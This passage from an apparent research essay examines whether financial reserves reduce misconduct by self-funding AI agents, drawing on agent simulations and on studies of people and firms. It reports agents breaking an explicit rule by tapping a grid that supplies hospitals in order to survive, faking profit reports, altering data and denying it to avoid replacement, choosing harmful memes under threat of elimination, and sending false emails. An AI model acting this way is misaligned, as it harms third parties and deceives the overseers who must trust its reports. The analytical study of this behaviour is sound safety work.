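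Biais and colleagues propose making the project smaller as a last resort, when the manager no longer has enough to lose. At a quarter of the size, the agent in this example saves only 50 cents a day by skipping checks, so having $50 at stake is enough to motivate care. Their best contract also withholds payment after an accident and allows the project to grow only after a long period without one. An agent with $300 at stake would lose $200 in a first accident, and the remaining $100 would be enough only if the project were cut to half its original size. The operator of a self-funding agent could similarly restrict how many customers the agent may serve, or what it may do without approval, whenever it has little left to lose.

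The condition also implies that a reserve encourages care only if the agent would forfeit it after causing an accident. $W$ measures what the agent could lose by causing an accident, so money that it keeps whatever happens has no effect. The prospect of steady future work also encourages care, even if the agent has little cash today.

### Whether distressed firms gamble

In theory, owners of failing firms have a reason to gamble, but many firms do the opposite. Gilje found that American oil and gas companies took less risk as they approached financial distress. The industry is a good place to look for gambling because a well takes at most a few months to drill and a lucky one could rescue a struggling company. Companies also have to report spending on exploratory wells, which are drilled to find new deposits, separately from spending on wells in proven fields. In the sample, 26% of exploratory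 wells failed, compared with 4% of the others.

Gilje's 2015 working paper covers 184 companies from 1997 to 2010, a period that includes the price collapses of 1998 and 2008. These collapses hurt companies with similar debts to different degrees, depending on how much oil and how much gas they owned. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% among the hardest-hit companies and from 4% to 18% in a matched group. On average, companies in the sample put 32% of their investment into risky exploration. The hardest-hit companies cut their share by about three-quarters of that average, relative to the matched group.

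Pressure from lenders may explain why these companies didn't gamble. Those with short-term debt, large bank loans and strict loan conditions made most of the cuts. None of the loan agreements restricted exploration itself, but a bank gains influence over a company that breaks its financial conditions, and a company that must renew its loans soon has to keep its lenders' trust. Gilje did not assign these kinds of debt at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

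*In the Path of the Storm* (2019), by Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, reports that moderately distressed industrial firms responded to a hurricane strike by investing in riskier and less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had broken their loan conditions and their creditors had gained control. This suggests that distress tempts firms to gamble, but that lenders who can step in often prevent it.

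Self-funding agents usually have no such lender. Gilje also discusses another reason for caution, which is that a firm's manager will need another job if the firm fails. But an agent that shuts down permanently has no later career to protect, and one that can open a new wallet under a new name can leave its reputation behind. The findings about firms are therefore weak grounds for expecting agents to behave well near a cutoff. They do suggest an inexpensive safeguard, which is to have a person review an agent's work once its runway falls below a set number of days.

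### Posting a bond

Reputation is a poor safeguard near a cutoff, because it works only on an agent that expects to keep trading. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, a simulated online market in which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. The researchers asked the sellers what they would do if the market were about to close and their reputations disappear. Every seller chose to switch to low-quality goods every time. In the market itself, sellers who relied on reputation alone wiped their record and started again about 11 times per run.

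A bond, which is money that an agent hands over in advance and forfeits if someone proves misconduct, doesn't depend on the future in this way. It can also offset the profit motive that a reserve leaves in place. In the version of the $50 example where the shortcut succeeds 60% of the time, the agent with $100 earns $6 more on average by cheating. Customers catch it the other 40% of the time, so a bond of more than $15 would make honest work the better choice.

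Lei and colleagues tested a bond of this kind. High-quality goods cost a seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while low-quality goods cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, so a seller could make $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality, but only $4 by selling a high-quality one. In one version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a claim, staking $8 on its truth. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and if it was false, the seller lost the $8. If $p$ is the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim, a seller who lies under a warrant earns an average of $6 - 8p$ dollars, so honesty is more profitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

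The researchers also put some of the sellers under financial pressure by posting messages in their chat channel. One message announced higher platform fees. Another said that a loan payment of $8,400 was due in seven days and the account held only $2,100. A third said that competitors had cut their prices by 18 to 25%. The table gives the average number of deceptive sales per run across five runs.

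| Message to the sellers | Without warrants | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated deception under fee pressure and debt, but made little difference in the price war. The table doesn't show that pressure made sellers more honest, because the sellers under pressure could also message each other, while those who received no warning could not.

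Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weaker in a price war because the price war squeezes honest sellers' profits. But the platform fixed all prices and costs, so no seller's profit margin changed. The sellers only read that competitors were charging less. The result may also be partly due to chance, since deception in the price war varied widely between runs. The fees and debt were also fictional. Every seller's budget returned to $18 at the start of each round, and none could go bankrupt. The experiment therefore shows how sellers respond to alarming messages about money, but not what they would do if they were really running out.

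It is also unclear why the warrants worked. They were optional, and buyers bought everything on offer, with or without a warrant. A seller interested only in profit would have skipped the warrant, lied, and kept the full $6. Something other than the threat of losing $8 must have made the sellers more honest. The instructions explaining the warrants may have drawn their attention to honesty. If so, a bond might deter other models more or less than its size suggests.

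Bonds have two further problems for an agent really close to its cutoff. First, an agent facing certain shutdown has little reason to care about losing its bond. If it has $20 and a $50 bill due, it still can't survive through honest work, and a bond returned only after it shuts down is worth nothing to it. Second, the bond can create the shortage that leads to cheating. An agent with $50 can earn $10 honestly and pay its bill. But if $15 is locked up in a bond when the bill is due, honest work leaves it with only $45 to spend, and the shortcut is again its only chance. The simulation avoided this problem because the sellers' budgets had to cover only the cost of making the goods, so no seller was too poor to offer a warrant.

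A bond therefore works best for an agent that can post it and still pay its bills. The owner could post the bond instead, which would leave the agent's balance untouched, but the agent would then lose nothing by cheating unless the owner penalized it in some other way.

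## Whether larger reserves make AI agents behave better

The obvious way to test slack is to give otherwise identical agents different balances and count how often each group cheats. Researchers have rarely done this. Most have changed the threat in the prompt or the supply of paid work, and some have only looked for patterns in agents' behavior. Unlike an experiment, such a pattern can't show that shortage causes misconduct, because it may have some other cause. It also matters whether an agent was actually running out of something or had only read that it was.

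### Three levels of power

The closest thing to a direct test is DECIDE-SIM, a simulation from *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025). It placed four copies of the same language model in a simulated building for 13 turns. Each copy lost one unit of power a turn and shut down permanently if it reached zero. The permitted way to recharge was to take up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. A copy could also tap the city grid, which gave 10 units and never ran out. The prompt included a rule against this and an explanation that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, so tapping it directly harmed people.

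By the researchers' count, an agent needed 12.5 units to last the game. They ran the simulation at three levels of resources.

| Level | Each agent's power at the start | Shared battery | Extra power each agent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 15 | 15 | None |
| High | 30 | 30 | None |

Even at the low level, the battery held exactly enough for all four agents if they shared it equally. Each agent had a reserve of 2.5 units at the medium level and 17.5 at the high level, which was more than a second game would need.

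Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, running ten games per model at each level. Five models changed their behaviour significantly between levels. The next table shows their average number of grid taps per game, out of the 52 turns four agents have in total.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
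| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Between the low and high levels, the share of turns spent tapping the grid fell from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 38% for Qwen 2.5 72B. These are large improvements, but agents with more than twice the power they needed still took it from hospitals on over a third of their turns.

The other six models did not change significantly. Llama 3.3 70B tapped the grid about five times a game at every level, and Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever did. Extra power helped Claude's agents survive, however. Only 45% of them lasted the game at the low level, because they neither tapped the grid nor shared the battery well, while all of them survived at the medium level. Averaged over all 11 models, taps fell from 14.4 a game at the low level to 13.4 at the medium level and 11.2 at the high level.

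Most of the improvement came from doubling a supply of power that was already sufficient. This fits poorly with the theory that agents misbehave to escape a cutoff. If they did, most of the improvement should have come between the low and medium levels, where the need for more power disappears. Between those levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell only from 69% to 66%, and the DeepSeek model's rose.

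Survival can't have been the reason for most of the taps. At the low level, each Gemini 2.0 Flash agent tapped the grid nine times on average, collecting 90 units when the game required only 12.5. The first tap would have been enough for the agent to survive to the end, and each of the other eight did just as much harm.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they didn't know when they had enough. In one game, evidently at the medium level, a Gemini agent with 13 units and 11 turns to go decided it needed more. By turn 5 it had 16 units, about twice what it could still use, but it called this "dangerously low" and tapped the grid. Its instructions were to survive by maintaining its power, with no amount given at which it could stop. Mullainathan and Shafir define scarcity by how much one feels one needs, so under their definition this agent still faced scarcity. A reserve might therefore work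 better if the prompt also included how long the reserve would last.

DECIDE-SIM has two limitations as a test of reserves. The shared battery grew with each agent's own store, so richer agents also had a better honest alternative to tapping the grid. Agents with fewer than 5 units also saw a warning that they were in a personal crisis, which an agent starting with 30 would never see. But the warning probably mattered little to the worst offenders, since they tapped the grid so often that they would rarely have fallen that low.

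Mohammadi and Yavari also added three sentences to the prompt, telling agents that tapping the grid made them feel guilty and want to put things right, and that exchanging power with others made them feel satisfied and connected. At the low level, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36.0 to 8.5 a game, a much bigger drop than from tripling its power. Qwen 2.5 72B's taps fell from 31.3 to 20.8, about as much as with triple the power. Some agents got around the wording by planning to tap the grid first and make amends afterwards. When the program reported guilt only after an agent had tapped the grid, Qwen's taps fell to 6.9. An operator with little money to spare might get more from changing the prompt than from a larger reserve.

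All 11 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how today's agents behave. More recent experiments used stronger models, but most varied something other than the reserve.

### The threat of elimination

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as investors in internet memes. In each round, the agent read a news story and an online discussion about a real event. It then chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned points called karma. Some of the memes used slurs, mocked people's disabilities or presented invented claims about public figures as fact. The prompt warned that offensive memes had a 30% chance of being removed and penalized.

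Harmful memes were a bad bet. If $b$ is a meme's base value, an ordinary funny meme posted in the right community earned $6b$. A harmful one earned $6b$ if it stayed up and lost $4b$ if moderators removed it, so on average it earned

$$0.7 \times 6b - 0.3 \times 4b = 3b$$

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The agents did not see these formulas, so they had to guess which memes would do well, and many seem to have assumed that offensive ones would.

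In the normal version of the game, the agent had to raise its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the "desperation" version, the target was 50,000, and the prompt included a threat of elimination and a run of recent losses attributed to cautious play. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Sakib and colleagues added its parts one at a time for three of the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B).

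| Contents of the prompt | Change in harmful choices from the normal version, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher target | +9.3 |
| Higher target and threat of elimination | +29.3 |
| The same, plus a history of losses | +14.4 |
| The same, plus blame | +17.6 |

The threat of elimination tripled the effect of the higher target. Including the history of losses halved the effect. It is hard to see why past losses would weaken it, so some of this variation may be noise.

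A second, more tightly controlled test gave the same three models the same 33 events in the same order, with the same starting position and the same random outcomes for removals. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, a rise of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 17.3). This was less than half the 20-point rise that the threat produced in the first test. A higher target alone had no detectable effect this time. Neither did an instruction to pursue karma aggressively, or threatening language without an elimination rule.

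When the researchers sorted 380 of these "harmful" choices by hand, they judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy. Part of the increase under pressure may therefore be bad taste rather than serious misconduct.

### Changing the rule or enlarging the balance

MemeEconomy supports softening the cutoff more than enlarging the balance. The agents chose harmful memes from the first round and did not choose them more often as the game went on. If a shrinking balance had caused this, their behaviour should have worsened as they lost karma. Instead, they seem to have responded to the rule as soon as they read it.

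Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament among all ten models. Agents with above-median karma chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time, and those below the median chose them 37.8% of the time. This comparison is only a correlation, because different models ended up rich and poor, but it gives no sign that a higher balance improved behaviour.

A gentler rule might therefore improve behavior more than extra money would. An operator could suspend an agent when its balance reaches zero and let it resume later, as iLands does, and describe this plainly in the prompt. But MemeEconomy compared a threat of elimination with no such threat, and did not test suspension. Some agents might treat suspension as nearly as bad as elimination.

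The experiment also did not vary how far an agent was from the cutoff while keeping the rule the same. In the sample prompt, the agent has 13,240 karma and faces elimination at 10,000. The same model might choose fewer harmful memes if it had 40,000, in which case a reserve would help.

How much a reserve can help depends on what triggers the cutoff. If an agent is cut off when its balance falls below 10,000 karma, another 20,000 puts it well above the threshold. If it is cut off unless it reaches 50,000, the extra karma only starts it closer to the target, and raising the target by the same amount would cancel the benefit. Sakib and colleagues describe the threat in both ways. AgentForge's 90-day deadline for making a profit is a cutoff based on performance. A longer deadline can protect an agent from such a rule, but a larger balance can't.

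The models were also probably not trying to save themselves. When the researchers repeated the game with the models advising a client instead of investing for themselves, under the same pressure in the prompt, harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average. That is hard to explain if the models chose harmful memes to stay in the game, but it makes sense if reading about a desperate situation prompts desperate choices, much as strengthening the "desperate" vector did in Claude. If so, a reserve would help mainly by changing the situation that the agent reads about.

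Pressure also made misconduct harder to detect. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, its assessment mentioned some harm or risk every time in the normal version, but only 43% of the time in the desperation version. Sakib and colleagues measured this by searching for words such as "offensive" and "backlash", a crude method whose results agreed only moderately with the verdicts of other models. Still, an operator who relies on an agent's stated reasoning may see fewer warnings just when the agent is behaving worse.

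Harsher enforcement did not help. When the researchers raised the stated probability of removal from 30% to 50%, harmful choices under full pressure went from 40.4% to 42.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger fines also did little in De Courson and Nettle's model. But the AI agents also misjudged the odds, since harmful memes made them less likely to reach safety.

### Faked accounts

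In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a model was threatened with replacement over a company's losses rather than its own. It acted as the financial manager of a fictional company, reading the company's revenue and expenses and reporting the annual profit to the board for five years in a row. The prompt said that the board would keep the agent if the company made money, but would decommission and replace it after consecutive losses. It also said that nobody monitored what the agent did to the raw data.

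The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years. Lu and colleagues ran four models five times each. The table gives the number of those runs in which each model reported a false profit.

| Model | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
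| GLM-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate, so the models could clearly do the sums, but 31 of the 60 reports for the losing years were false. The models often also altered the raw data to match the false report. When questioned later, every model except GLM-4.5 denied changing anything, even when shown evidence.

Each model had only five runs, so a single run changes its rate by 20 percentage points, and differences between the models mean little. The overall rise from 7 false reports in 2022 to 14 in 2024 is more interesting, because we would expect it if agents cheat more as dismissal approaches. But each run was one continuous conversation, so an agent that faked the 2022 report also had that lie to protect in 2023.

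The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal, because the prompt included the threat in both good and bad years. An agent with a real profit has no reason to invent one. Some agents might have made bad figures look better just to please the board, and measuring how many would require a version with the losses but without the threat. The note that nobody was watching may also have encouraged the fraud.

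This agent had no money, and its dismissal depended on the company's results. A reserve would have made no difference, but the board could have removed part of its motive to fake reports by promising to judge it on their accuracy. Lu and colleagues instead added a threat, warning the agent that it would also be dismissed if it failed to act fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking reports, but Gemini 2.5 Pro faked them in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in four and Qwen3-235B in one. The weak effect on Gemini and DeepSeek is understandable, since the threatened penalty was no worse than what honest reporting would have brought.

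Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 short dilemmas in which an AI system could save itself by harming society. They asked each model for the choice it would show to users and for a secret "inner" choice. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its secret ones. This is weak evidence about how the model would act, because asking for thoughts nobody will ever see practically invites a model to contradict its public answer. However, Claude Opus 4.1 made a harmful secret choice in only 2.9% of cases when given the same request, though it refused to answer about a third of the time.

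### Shortages that arise during a run

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, and shortages result from their own trading. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The starting money would cover 250 days of fees, so the agents begin with some slack. The simulation ends an agent's business only after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees, which gives the agent time to recover.

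*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 models. It classed an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About one email in eight was misaligned, although nothing in the instructions encouraged this. False claims accounted for about two-thirds of these emails.

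The researchers then looked at each sender's circumstances just before it wrote. They did not control those circumstances, so their findings are correlations, which they report as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means misaligned emails were more likely.

For agents whose revenue had been falling for three days, the odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 2.45), so there was no sign that falling revenue made agents less honest. But the researchers could calculate the trend for only 196 emails, and the interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm. This result is therefore weak evidence against the argument for slack.

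Agents with unusually low stock sent more misaligned emails, with an odds ratio of 1.58, enough to raise a 12% chance to about 18%. That result used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the emails, and the link was weaker when other models classified them. The odds ratio was 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and both results were consistent with no link. When Li and colleagues counted only the emails that all three models classified as misaligned, the odds ratio fell to 1.10.

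Low stock is also different from low funds, since an agent with empty machines may have plenty of cash and need goods from a rival. It will then write more about payments and deliveries, the subject of most of the false claims, so it has more chances to say something untrue. Poor record-keeping could also leave an agent with both empty machines and a wrong idea of what it had paid for. A cash reserve would not fix either of these causes.

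The emails also cast doubt on the idea that agents skip checks mainly to save money. Only about a fifth of the emails with a claim that the agent's tools could verify came immediately after the agent checked any such claim. But checking didn't seem to help much. Agents could have corrected all 137 of their false claims about payments by using their bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. A larger budget might pay for more checks without making the agents use the results.

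The strongest association was with the email an agent received, not with shortage. Agents that had recently received a misaligned email were more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65). If that link is causal, a well-funded agent could start behaving badly after dealing with a poor one, and an operator would have to consider the reserves of its agent's trading partners as well as those of the agent itself.

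*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that is closer to a self-funding agent's situation, because thinking itself reduces how long the agent can keep running. Five small models use energy for every token they generate, and the larger ones use more per token. They earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation treats as jobs. An agent that runs out of energy becomes inactive, but can resume if another agent donates energy to it.

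Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs on offer from 12 to 6 a round. The agents' starting reserves stayed the same, so this tested lower income rather than less slack. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either 12 or 6 jobs. With 6 jobs, one of the two larger models ran out of energy sooner than it had with 12, and the other lasted slightly longer.

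Agents showed little sign of gambling on risky jobs when work was scarce. The hardest jobs offered the largest rewards but carried the highest risk of earning nothing. In the competitive version, agents chose these for 38% of their attempts when work was plentiful and 33% when it was scarce. In a cooperative version, where the goal was to maximise the group's energy, the share rose slightly under scarcity, from 36% to 39%. Several agents also spent less energy per round under scarcity, perhaps because they were being careful or because they had fewer job listings to read. Each version had only five runs, and the differences are small.

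The simulation provides even less evidence about deception. In a separate experiment with the usual number of jobs, agents could spend 10 energy to sabotage a job so that it earned nothing for anyone. Only one of the five models did this, four times in all. Hansen and colleagues did not test sabotage when jobs were scarce, so we don't know whether scarcity would have made it more common.

### Misconduct without shortage, and differences between models

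Bottleneck Labs paid for its agents' computing during its business trials, and at least two of the agents still lied and sent spam.

These trials did not fully test abundance, though, because the agents had little cash, short deadlines and instructions to make money. Bottleneck Labs also ran no matching trial with a tight token budget, and the agents might have behaved even worse if they had had to pay for their own tokens. The trials do show that removing one kind of shortage can leave serious misconduct in place, as did the highest level of DECIDE-SIM.

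The choice of model may matter more than the size of the reserve. At the low level of DECIDE-SIM, every agent started equally short of power. Mohammadi and Yavari counted an average of 36 grid taps a game by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fewer than one by Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, another Google model. Claude 3.5 Haiku tapped the grid only once in all ten games.

The two Google models differ by about 35 taps a game, while extra power reduced taps by at most 11.6, for Qwen 2.5 72B. Gemini 2.0 Flash still tapped the grid about 25 times a game with three times as much power, so an operator worried about harm would have done much better to switch models. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents committed almost no misconduct for a reserve to prevent, though a reserve did keep more of them running.

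Operators would have to compare models under pressure, because a low rate of misconduct in ordinary conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour near a cutoff. In the normal version of MemeEconomy, Mistral Small and Qwen3-235B both chose harmful memes about 31% of the time. Under the threat of elimination and the other pressures, the rate rose to 38% for Mistral Small and 58% for Qwen3-235B.

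## Whether money reduces misconduct by people and firms

Researchers can learn more about whether money reduces misconduct by studying people who gained or lost money for reasons outside their control than by comparing rich and poor. Governments, charities and lotteries often cause such gains and losses. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that American men in the poorest tenth by income are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the richest tenth. In Sweden the ratio is 20. But illness, poor schooling or a criminal record can make someone both poor and more likely to offend, so these ratios don't show what would happen if the poorest men had more money.

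### Losing a disability benefit

In the United States, Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays monthly benefits to poor people with disabilities, including children. A welfare reform enacted on August 22, 1996 required officials to reassess recipients when they turned 18, using the stricter adult test of whether they were able to work. Officials reassessed almost nobody who had turned 18 before that date, but nearly 90% of those who turned 18 soon after it. *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022) compares young people whose 18th birthdays fell on either side of that date and who were otherwise similar.

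Turning 18 after the cutoff raised the chance of losing the benefit by 36 percentage points, and losing it cost a person nearly $10,000 a year. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith scaled up the difference between people who turned 18 before and after the cutoff to estimate the effect of losing the benefit. The table shows this effect on criminal charges per person between ages 18 and 38, with intervals calculated from their reported standard errors.

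| Type of charge | Average just before the cutoff | Change after losing SSI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that bring in money | 0.63 | +0.38 | +0.17 to +0.59 |
| Theft (included above) | 0.26 | +0.24 | +0.11 to +0.37 |
| All other crimes | 1.59 | +0.10 | −0.30 to +0.50 |
| Violence other than robbery (included above) | 0.38 | +0.08 | −0.06 to +0.22 |

Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and prostitution, rose by about 60%, but other charges hardly changed. The share of people with at least one money-making charge rose from 24% to 33%, while the share earning at least $15,000 in a given year rose only from 11% to 16%. More of these young people replaced the lost income illegally than through steady work.

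The effect also persisted as the difference in income shrank. Many people in the comparison group later left SSI for other reasons, so the gap in who received it fell from 45 percentage points in 1997–2001 to 14 points in 2007–2012. Over the same period, the effect on the chance of being charged with a money-making crime grew from 3.6 to 5.7 points. Almost nobody who had turned to crime in the first years moved into steady work later. A criminal record may have kept them out of jobs, and the recession that began in 2007 probably led others who had been working to turn to crime.

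Removing one person saved the government about $49,000 over two decades, including the tax on the person's extra earnings, but cost it about $41,000 in policing, courts and prisons. Victims lost another $85,600 by a conservative estimate. An owner who doesn't give an AI agent a reserve may likewise save a little money while causing losses to strangers.

### Emergency help with the rent

A call center in Chicago offers something closer to a reserve for a bad month. Residents who face eviction or disconnection after a setback such as losing a job can ask for a single payment toward their rent, a deposit or a utility bill. Rent payments are capped at $300 to $1,500, depending on which charity or agency pays. Callers qualify only if the payment would solve the immediate crisis and their income would cover their housing costs afterwards. Funds run out and return unpredictably, so whether an eligible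 caller gets help depends largely on when they call. *Does Emergency Financial Assistance Reduce Crime?* (Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan, 2018) compares the later arrests of 8,655 eligible callers, half of whom had called when funds were available.

Callers who found funds available were 0.87 percentage points, or 51%, less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, and the difference lasted at least three years. But their arrests for property crime rose. Most of the increase was in shoplifting by heads of families about a year after the call, particularly those who had asked for help with a deposit on a new home. Palmer and colleagues suggest that the money helped some families sign leases they couldn't keep up with, and that they stole when the lease came up for renewal.

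Both results call for some caution. The fall of 51% implies that only about 1.7% of callers without funds had a violent arrest, so the finding rests on a few dozen people. Callers with and without funds also differed on six of 39 background characteristics, more than chance would usually produce, although the differences were small. *Does Nothing Stop a Bullet Like a Job?* (Ludwig and Schnepel, 2024) reviewed the wider research and found the reverse pattern, concluding that policies to relieve economic desperation reduce property crime but have little systematic effect on violence.

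### Winning the lottery

Cesarini and colleagues studied extra wealth rather than relief from a crisis. They matched about 281,000 Swedish lottery players to records of criminal convictions, and compared only players whose prizes differed by chance, such as people with the same number of tickets in the same draw. Each $100,000 won raised the estimated chance of a conviction over the next seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 0.11 points. The estimate for crimes committed for economic gain was also close to zero.

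A U.S. study compared winners of large and small prizes, using people who would win eight years later to adjust for other differences between the two groups. Among nearly 1.2 million winners, each $100,000 raised the chance of going to prison by a statistically insignificant 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.15%. The data rule out a reduction of more than 0.07 percentage points.

These estimates are precise enough to show that money explains little of the gap in convictions between rich and poor. If it explained the whole gap in Sweden, a 10% rise in income would cut the chance of a conviction by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. On the same scale, the lottery results rule out a cut of more than 0.08 points.

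### Relief of need and extra wealth

One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish relief of need, which is money for things someone can't do without, from extra wealth, which is anything beyond that. Losing SSI would then push people into theft because they can no longer pay for food or rent, while a lottery prize would change little because most winners could already pay for them. A desperation threshold would produce this pattern, since a gain or loss of money changes someone's motive only if it moves them across the threshold.

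The timing of benefit payments supports this explanation. Palmer and colleagues describe research by Foley on American cities that pay benefits at the start of the month, where property crime falls when the money arrives and rises as people spend it. They also describe a study in which theft fell when the authorities spread payments across the month. The total amount was the same, so theft depended on whether people had any money left.

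But the lottery data count against this distinction. If relieving need reduces crime, prizes should have reduced it among the poorest winners. Cesarini and colleagues found no such reduction among the poorest tenth in either country. In Sweden, convictions in that group rose with the size of the prize, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. People with low incomes don't always have unpaid bills, and Sweden's safety net covers many basic needs, but these points explain the American result less well.

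Another explanation, from Cesarini and colleagues, is that SSI prevented crime partly because recipients could lose it by offending. The government suspends the benefit while a recipient is in jail and ends it after more than 12 months, whereas lottery winners keep their prizes.

Deshpande and Mueller-Smith considered whether people offended because they no longer had a benefit to lose, and judged this less important than the lost income. If it were the reason, people should have committed more of every crime that leads to prison, but violent charges did not clearly rise. Two things weaken this test. The interval in the table includes an increase in violent charges of nearly 60%, and people may consider their benefits when planning a theft but not when hitting someone in anger. The monthly cycle in property crime is better evidence for need, because the benefit a recipient would lose by going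 to prison changes little over the month.

Other research on cash support is mixed. Cesarini and colleagues cite an early experiment in which payments to released prisoners reduced reoffending, and a larger follow-up that found no effect. Of four studies on barring people with drug convictions from welfare or food stamps, two found that it increased crime and two found no effect. The SSI result is therefore at the high end of the evidence and is a poor guide to the usual effect of losing income.

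### Cheating in lean months

Criminal records miss most misconduct, including nearly all small lies. Experimenters can study it more directly by paying people for a result that only the participant can see, so that participants can lie without consequences. In *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, Aksoy and Palma (2019) tested coffee farmers this way in an isolated Guatemalan village where people earn well for five months of the year and poorly for the other seven. They tested the farmers in both periods and found that scarcity made no difference to cheating. In *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters*, Palma concluded that people inclined to cheat will do so whether they are rich or poor.

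Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Does poverty negate the impact of social norms on cheating?*, ran a similar experiment with 568 low-income rice farmers in Thailand. Again, the farmers were as willing to cheat before the harvest as after it. But some were reminded of the social norm against cheating, and this reduced cheating only after the harvest, when they had more money. This suggests that slack might make another safeguard work even if it doesn't reduce misconduct by itself.

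Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before their harvest than after it, but farmers in Guatemala and Thailand were no less honest before theirs. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity leads to dishonesty by impairing reasoning. Either the effect on reasoning doesn't occur everywhere, or people can reason worse without lying more.

A much larger study reached a different conclusion about a less predictable loss. Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Rock Bottom*, tested 5,664 Kenyan adults with a game in which each participant silently chose heads or tails, watched five coins land, and then said which side they had chosen. The more coins that matched, the more they earned. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest players should pick the better-paying side only half the time. If a share $c$ of players lie, and half of the rest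 are lucky, the share reporting the better side is

$$r = c + \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 2r - 1$$

If 71.2% of players report the better side, for example, the estimated cheating rate is 42.4%.

Participants had been randomly assigned to two waves of interviews. The first ended in February 2020, just before the Covid-19 crisis. The second ran from October 2020 to October 2021, when typical earnings in the sample were down by 51%. The table gives the estimated cheating rates.

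| Payoff from lying | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 55% |
| Medium | 45% | 75% |
| High | 56% | 86% |

Overall, cheating rose from 43% to 72%. Hardship and temptation had effects of similar size, since people cheated about as often for a low payoff during the crisis as for a high one before it. People also cheated a lot for reasons other than the crisis, and a reserve would not prevent that kind of misconduct in AI agents.

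The pandemic changed more than people's incomes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, but Alfonsi and colleagues give several reasons to think money was the main cause. Earnings fell more than twice as much in cities as in the countryside, and cheating rose by 38 percentage points in cities compared with 19 in the countryside. Participants' health did not get worse. Asking some participants about their savings and debts just before the game increased cheating during the crisis but not before it.

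Cheating also kept rising, to over 90% by the end of the interviews. Alfonsi and colleagues think that people came to expect dishonesty from others and so felt less bad about their own. If they're right, early help would be more valuable than the same help later.

Before the crisis, however, Kenyan farmers cheated at much the same rate throughout the year, which agrees with the results from Guatemala and Thailand. Farmers can prepare for the lean months because they know when they are coming, whereas people can't prepare for a sudden loss that lasts for months. But the monthly rise in property crime shows that even a predictable shortage can matter to people who have nothing saved.

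### Safety and honesty at work

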